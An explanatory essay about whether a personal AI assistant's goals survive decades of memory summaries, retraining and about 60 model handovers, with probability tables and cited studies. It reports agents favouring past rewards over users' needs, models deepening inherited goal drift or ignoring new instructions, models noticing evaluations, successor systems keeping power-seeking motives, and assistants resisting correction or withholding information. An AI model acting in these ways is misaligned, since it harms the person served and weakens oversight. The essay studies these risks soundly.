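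This kind of loss is easy to prevent. Chen copied the rule word for word into the context after every compaction. This took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero in the main tests, although the simplest version failed in some harder cases. In these experiments, the assistant had lost an instruction but its aim had not changed, and it behaved properly once it had the instruction again.

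Repeated summarising can also distort a memory without deleting it. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how the recorded strength of a preference can shift slightly with each summary. "Ana would rather not fly in winter" might become "Ana doesn't like flying" and later "Ana doesn't fly". The paper proposes measuring how far the current memory has moved from a reference record that nobody rewrites. This would help show where the memory differs from Ana's old statements, but somebody would have to decide which differences were distortions and which were real changes in her wishes.

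An assistant's memory of its own successes can do more damage, because it may change what the assistant aims at. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave seven leading models invented records of past actions and the feedback on them, then a new request. A customer-service agent whose refunds had earned good ratings offered a refund nobody had asked for, and a medical agent that had done well by calming people down suggested deep breathing to someone who had been shot. In more than 60 per cent of cases, leading models chose what had scored well before over what the user or the business needed. The researchers wrote the records to make this mistake tempting, so the figure doesn't measure how often it happens in ordinary use. Still, an assistant that remembers Ana's warm thanks whenever it agreed to something may learn to agree too often.

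Further training changes the model itself. Shao and colleagues also examined models that train themselves on tasks they have generated. Every model tested became less safe on the measures used, most of which concerned how it handled harmful requests. In two models followed for 200 training steps, the decline was gradual and cumulative. One computer-use agent avoided phishing websites before training but not afterwards. These results concern general safety, which nobody in the experiments was trying to preserve, but they show that a model can lose a tendency its training never targeted. If Ana's supplier retrained her assistant to complete tasks faster, the assistant might keep everything it knew about her but give that information less weight.

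### Sixty handovers

Over thirty years, even an assistant that never drifted would have to pass its goal on to other models, because developers regularly retire old ones. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Claude Opus 4.1 as retired exactly a year after the date in the model's name, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 after 14 months. Claude Opus 4.5 is due to follow in January 2027, after almost 15 months. According to *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the company scheduled the August 2025 version of GPT-5 to shut down in December 2026, after 16 months.

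At these rates, a supplier that kept each model for as long as possible would have to replace it between 22 and 30 times in thirty years. But suppliers often switch sooner to get a better model. Anthropic released five new versions of Opus in 2026, and a supplier that adopted every new version at that pace would make 150 replacements. Two a year, or 60 in all, is a reasonable figure between these extremes.

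Suppose each model takes its goal from the one before, and each handover preserves the goal with probability p, independently of the others. The goal then survives n handovers with probability p^n.

| Handovers in thirty years | Goal survives if p = 0.99 | Goal survives if p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 74% | 97% |
| 60 | 55% | 94% |
| 150 | 22% | 86% |

If each handover works 99 times out of 100, Ana has about a 55 per cent chance of an assistant that still serves her after 60 handovers. For a 95 per cent chance, each handover could fail only about once in 1,200 times.

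Establishing such a low failure rate would take a great deal of testing. In the experiments with temporary goals, Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no measured drift in what it bought in any of 240 runs. By the usual calculation, this shows with 95 per cent confidence that it fails in fewer than about 1.25 per cent of such runs. If 1.25 per cent of handovers failed, the goal would have only a 47 per cent chance of surviving 60 of them. To show that p is at least 0.999, testers would need about 3,000 successful handovers in a row.

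The assumption of independence may be too pessimistic or too optimistic. If the supplier uses the same sound procedure every time, success at one handover makes success at the others more likely, and the goal may survive all 60. If the procedure has a flaw, it may lose the same part of the goal every time. Drift can also be partial. If each handover moved the goal one unit in a random direction, the goal would typically end up about 8 units away after 60 handovers, because random steps partly cancel out. If every step went the same way, say towards whatever keeps customers subscribed, it would end up 60 units away.

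### When a new model inherits old records

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant experiments on handovers. Newer models managed the same simulated fund, with profit as their goal and pressure to favour the environment instead. On their own, all the newer models resisted this pressure for 30 steps with almost no drift, while the older GPT-4o mini gave in.

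The researchers then had each newer model take over from GPT-4o mini, giving it the full record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted from its goal. The system prompt still stated the original goal, and the newer model had ten steps to correct the drift.

| Model taking over | What it did |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini | Returned to the original goal consistently |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with step-by-step reasoning | Usually identified the right goal but struggled to carry it out |
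| Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, without it | Generally continued and deepened the drift |

In a version with a temporary goal lasting 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 recovered fully every time. Most of the others invested new money correctly but failed to sell the investments GPT-4o mini had left them. A good record in ordinary use therefore doesn't show that a model will resist drift inherited from another model. Obedience to the system prompt didn't predict this resistance either. Qwen followed the system prompt better than most when a user's message contradicted it, but was among the quickest to adopt GPT-4o mini's drift.

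Results were more encouraging in a second setting, a simulated emergency department where the models had to put insured patients first despite pressure to treat the sickest first. Most models recovered well after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Menon and colleagues suggest this was because ordering a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, but running Ana's affairs is surely more complicated than either.

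These runs were short, used 10 seeds for the fund and 5 for the hospital, and always had two opposed goals and a clear right answer. Each covered only one handover, so they don't show whether drift would grow or fade over several. They still suggest that, as a precaution, a successor should learn what Ana wants from her own words and choices, and treat its predecessor's actions as a record of what happened, which may include mistakes.

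### Checking against Ana

The calculation for 60 handovers assumes that each model copies its predecessor, so one failure affects every later model. The supplier could instead check each new model against Ana. Before the switch, she might answer twenty questions about recent decisions, and the supplier would compare her answers with the model's. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, which leaves time for this check.

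Let f be the chance that a handover spoils a good goal, and r the chance that a check finds and repairs a bad one. If checks never do harm, then

chance of a wrong goal after a handover = (1 − r) × [W + f × (1 − W)]

where W is the chance that the goal was already wrong. With r = 0, this gives the same result as before. With f = 0.01, the chance that Ana's assistant has the right goal after 60 handovers is as follows.

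| Chance that a check repairs a wrong goal | Right goal after 60 handovers |
|---|---|
| 0 (no checks) | 55% |
| 10% | 92% |
| 50% | 99% |

Even a weak check helps a lot, because an error missed at one handover can be caught at the next. The chance of a wrong goal soon settles at a low level instead of growing with the number of handovers.

But an assistant with a good chance of having the right goal after thirty years may still have pursued a wrong one along the way. With r = 0.5, the chance that at least one spoiled goal gets past its first check is 26 per cent. The assistant would then pursue the wrong goal for a year on average before a later check caught it, which is long enough to sell a flat or delete an archive.

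r also depends on the kind of error. If none of the twenty questions concerns family letters, r is zero for any mistake about them, however many times Ana answers. A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Menon and colleagues found some transcripts in which models recognised that they were in an evaluation. Years with the assistant may also have changed what Ana wants, so the supplier should also compare the new model with her dated statements from earlier years and ask her about any differences.

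### Why drift might be likely

An assistant that serves a person has to balance many aims, such as her health, her savings, her friendships and her freedom to change her mind. If it keeps learning after deployment, its understanding of each aim will change, and the balance between them may change too, even if nobody intends it to. We know of no general reason to expect the assistant to keep all of these aims as it learns.

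The essay *Value drift threat models* develops the worry for AI systems that build their own successors. It imagines a very capable system with a thousand separate motivations, one of which is a genuine concern for people. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The system builds a successor because its training rewarded making tools and thinking about its own thinking.
2. The successor has a different set of motivations. Some of them, like seeking power and improving one's intelligence, are useful for almost any purpose, so they tend to reappear in each generation.
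3. Concern for people does not have this advantage. Each successor also has a slightly different idea of what such concern means.
4. After many generations, only the motivations that every generation preserved are left.

The essay adds that a system designing its successor may not use all of its values. People who care about having fun often leave it out when they write moral philosophy, because they have to justify everything they say. A system might leave out a value in the same way, in a design it can't revise later. One reader objected that some momentous decisions are easy, such as whether to let an all-powerful being destroy the world. The essay replies that a harder choice would be whether to guarantee forever that humans exist, using a definition of "human" that almost matches ours.

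This mechanism is plausible, but the essay gives no data and doesn't estimate how likely it is. It also says the system might notice the change and stop it, or might instead regard it as moral progress. In Ana's case, the supplier rather than the assistant designs the successor, and the supplier's tests influence which traits are kept, as usefulness does in the essay. If the supplier measures speed, accuracy and whether customers renew, those will survive each replacement, but whatever it doesn't measure may disappear.

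New learning can also lead an assistant to reinterpret a goal whose wording stays the same. Suppose an assistant has the goal of keeping Ana safe, among others. As it learns more about medicine, it comes to count long-term health as part of safety and starts declining late dinner invitations on her behalf. Later it learns that stress is bad for the heart and starts withholding upsetting letters from her. Each step follows from better information, but Ana would never have agreed to an assistant that behaves this way. The assistant still has all the concepts involved, unlike when its world model is replaced and a concept is lost.

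In a comment on *Value drift threat models*, its author points out that as a system becomes more capable, it may seem to care less and less about its intended goal when it is only getting better at pursuing the goal it always had. Ana's assistant may never have understood "safe" as she did, but at first it knew too little for the difference to show.

### Why drift might be avoidable

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the most detailed case that goals can be preserved in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, and argue that institutions run by AGI could pursue almost any chosen set of values for millions of years.

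The argument begins with digital storage. People have always passed on their values with errors, but computers can copy information exactly by correcting the few mistakes that occur. Suppose a stored digit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing. If we keep three copies and go by the majority, the chance of reading the wrong digit falls to about 3 in a million. Keeping the copies in different places also protects the record from fire and theft. The same methods could preserve an entire AI system, including its judgements about cases that no written rule covers.

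Perfect storage is not enough, as Finnveden and his co-authors recognise. A system has to learn in order to be useful, and if its values are spread through its habits of thought, as ours seem to be, learning may change them. They suggest several safeguards:

- For an important decision, start a fresh copy of the original system, tell it only what it needs to know, and ask what it would do.
- Reset systems to a well-tested state whenever a task doesn't need a long memory.
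- Have other systems supervise and regularly retest those that do need one.
- Let many systems with slightly different experience vote.

Voting among assistants works well against random drift. If each of nine assistants has a 10 per cent chance of having drifted, independently of the rest, the chance that most of them have is below 0.1 per cent. But voting does not help if all nine learned the same wrong lesson from the same training, so Forethought recommends it only for drift that is effectively random.

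Some of this is already possible. Anthropic has promised to preserve its models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) for the long term. It also kept Claude Opus 3 available to paying users after retiring it in January 2026. Ana's supplier could ask an old model and a new one the same questions and show her where their answers differed. However, a company may not keep every model available, and Ana cannot force it to.

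Developers can also keep the goal outside the model. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) describes a small study in which ordinary code stored the plan of an agent playing a puzzle game and presented it at every turn. The agent never abandoned the plan with this store, but abandoned it at every step measured without it. This contrast is less impressive than it sounds, because the agent without the store never received the plan it was tested against and so could hardly have followed it. The main comparison also used only one game and three runs per condition, and no version of the agent completed a level.

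Supervision has had more practical success. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, trained one model to watch another and intervene when it strayed from its task. Across seven sets of questions that required searches, this raised performance by 6.66 points with less than one intervention per task on average. An untrained supervisor added only 1.84 points, and it made a team of five agents perform worse. Drift in these tasks usually meant something like searching again for a fact the agent had already found. The supervisor also knew the question the agent had to answer, but nobody can give a supervisor of Ana's assistant a complete statement of what she wants.

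A more theoretical argument is that a sufficiently capable agent will protect its goal without outside help. If an assistant wants Ana to have a good old age, it will judge any proposed change to that goal by whether the change would help her have one. A version of itself that cared about something else would serve her worse, so the assistant has a reason to avoid becoming that version. The argument is strongest for an agent that has a single coherent goal and can foresee how it will change. It is weaker for an assistant with many loosely connected aims, which may not notice a gradual shift or may not have settled which balance among them to defend.

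All these methods preserve whatever goal the assistant starts with. Forethought says that nobody yet knows how to give advanced AI the goals its builders intend, and argues only that a solution is feasible with enough time and effort. A fresh copy of the original system is a good judge only if the original was sound. An assistant with the wrong goal has just as strong an incentive to protect it, and so has a reason to resist correction. The argument that drift is likely also depends on how the system was first aligned, because it assumes that concern for people was only one motivation among many. A system whose main aim was to serve people, according to their own understanding of what that means, would have a strong reason to check each successor with them.

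### A wrong goal that never changes

If all 60 handovers copied the surname rule for "family" exactly, the assistant would still be throwing away letters from Ana's daughter when Ana was sixty-five. Its goals would not have drifted, and every test comparing a new model with its predecessor would give a perfect result.

Forethought uses *lock-in* to mean an event after which an important feature of the future is much less open than before. It worries about institutions that lock in badly chosen values, but also thinks some stability is needed to protect good ones, such as democracy. Ana's case is much smaller but has the same structure, because the more reliably the goal is copied, the more depends on getting it right in the first place.

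Suppose the chance that the assistant started with the right goal is 80 per cent, and use the earlier figure of f = 0.01.

| How the goal passes from model to model | Right goal after 60 handovers |
|---|---|
| Copied, with a 1% chance of failure each time | 44% |
| Copied perfectly | 80% |
| Copied with a 1% chance of failure, and checked against Ana (r = 0.5) | 99% |

Perfect copying preserves any mistake made in the first attempt, whereas checks can repair both an early mistranslation and later drift. The last row assumes that the questions would reveal the mistake. If Ana's supplier asked only whether the assistant should keep letters from her family, she and the assistant would both say yes but mean different people, so the check has to use actual letters, including some from her daughter.

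An assistant can also keep an old goal because it fails to respond to a new instruction. Menon and colleagues had models pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the goal in the system prompt to cutting emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without step-by-step reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit. Sonnet with reasoning usually switched, and the GPT and Gemini models did so reliably. A test that counted only departures from the original goal would have rated Qwen as highly stable.

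Some safeguards against drift would make this worse. Forethought notes that a very conservative institution could keep its systems away from any reasoning that might change their values, but this would end progress in philosophy. An assistant built on that principle might refuse to discuss Ana's doubts about her career because the discussion could change its idea of what she wants, and so it would keep pursuing the goals she had at thirty-five.

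Ana needs the assistant to keep its aim of serving her, and she needs to keep her power to correct it. The assistant's understanding of her wishes should remain open to change. Forethought describes a similar kind of institution, whose values could depend only on certain people's decisions. For Ana, this would mean that she could change the assistant's goal, but retraining, summaries and new models could not. Her decisions would be a weaker safeguard if the assistant chose what information she had when she made them.
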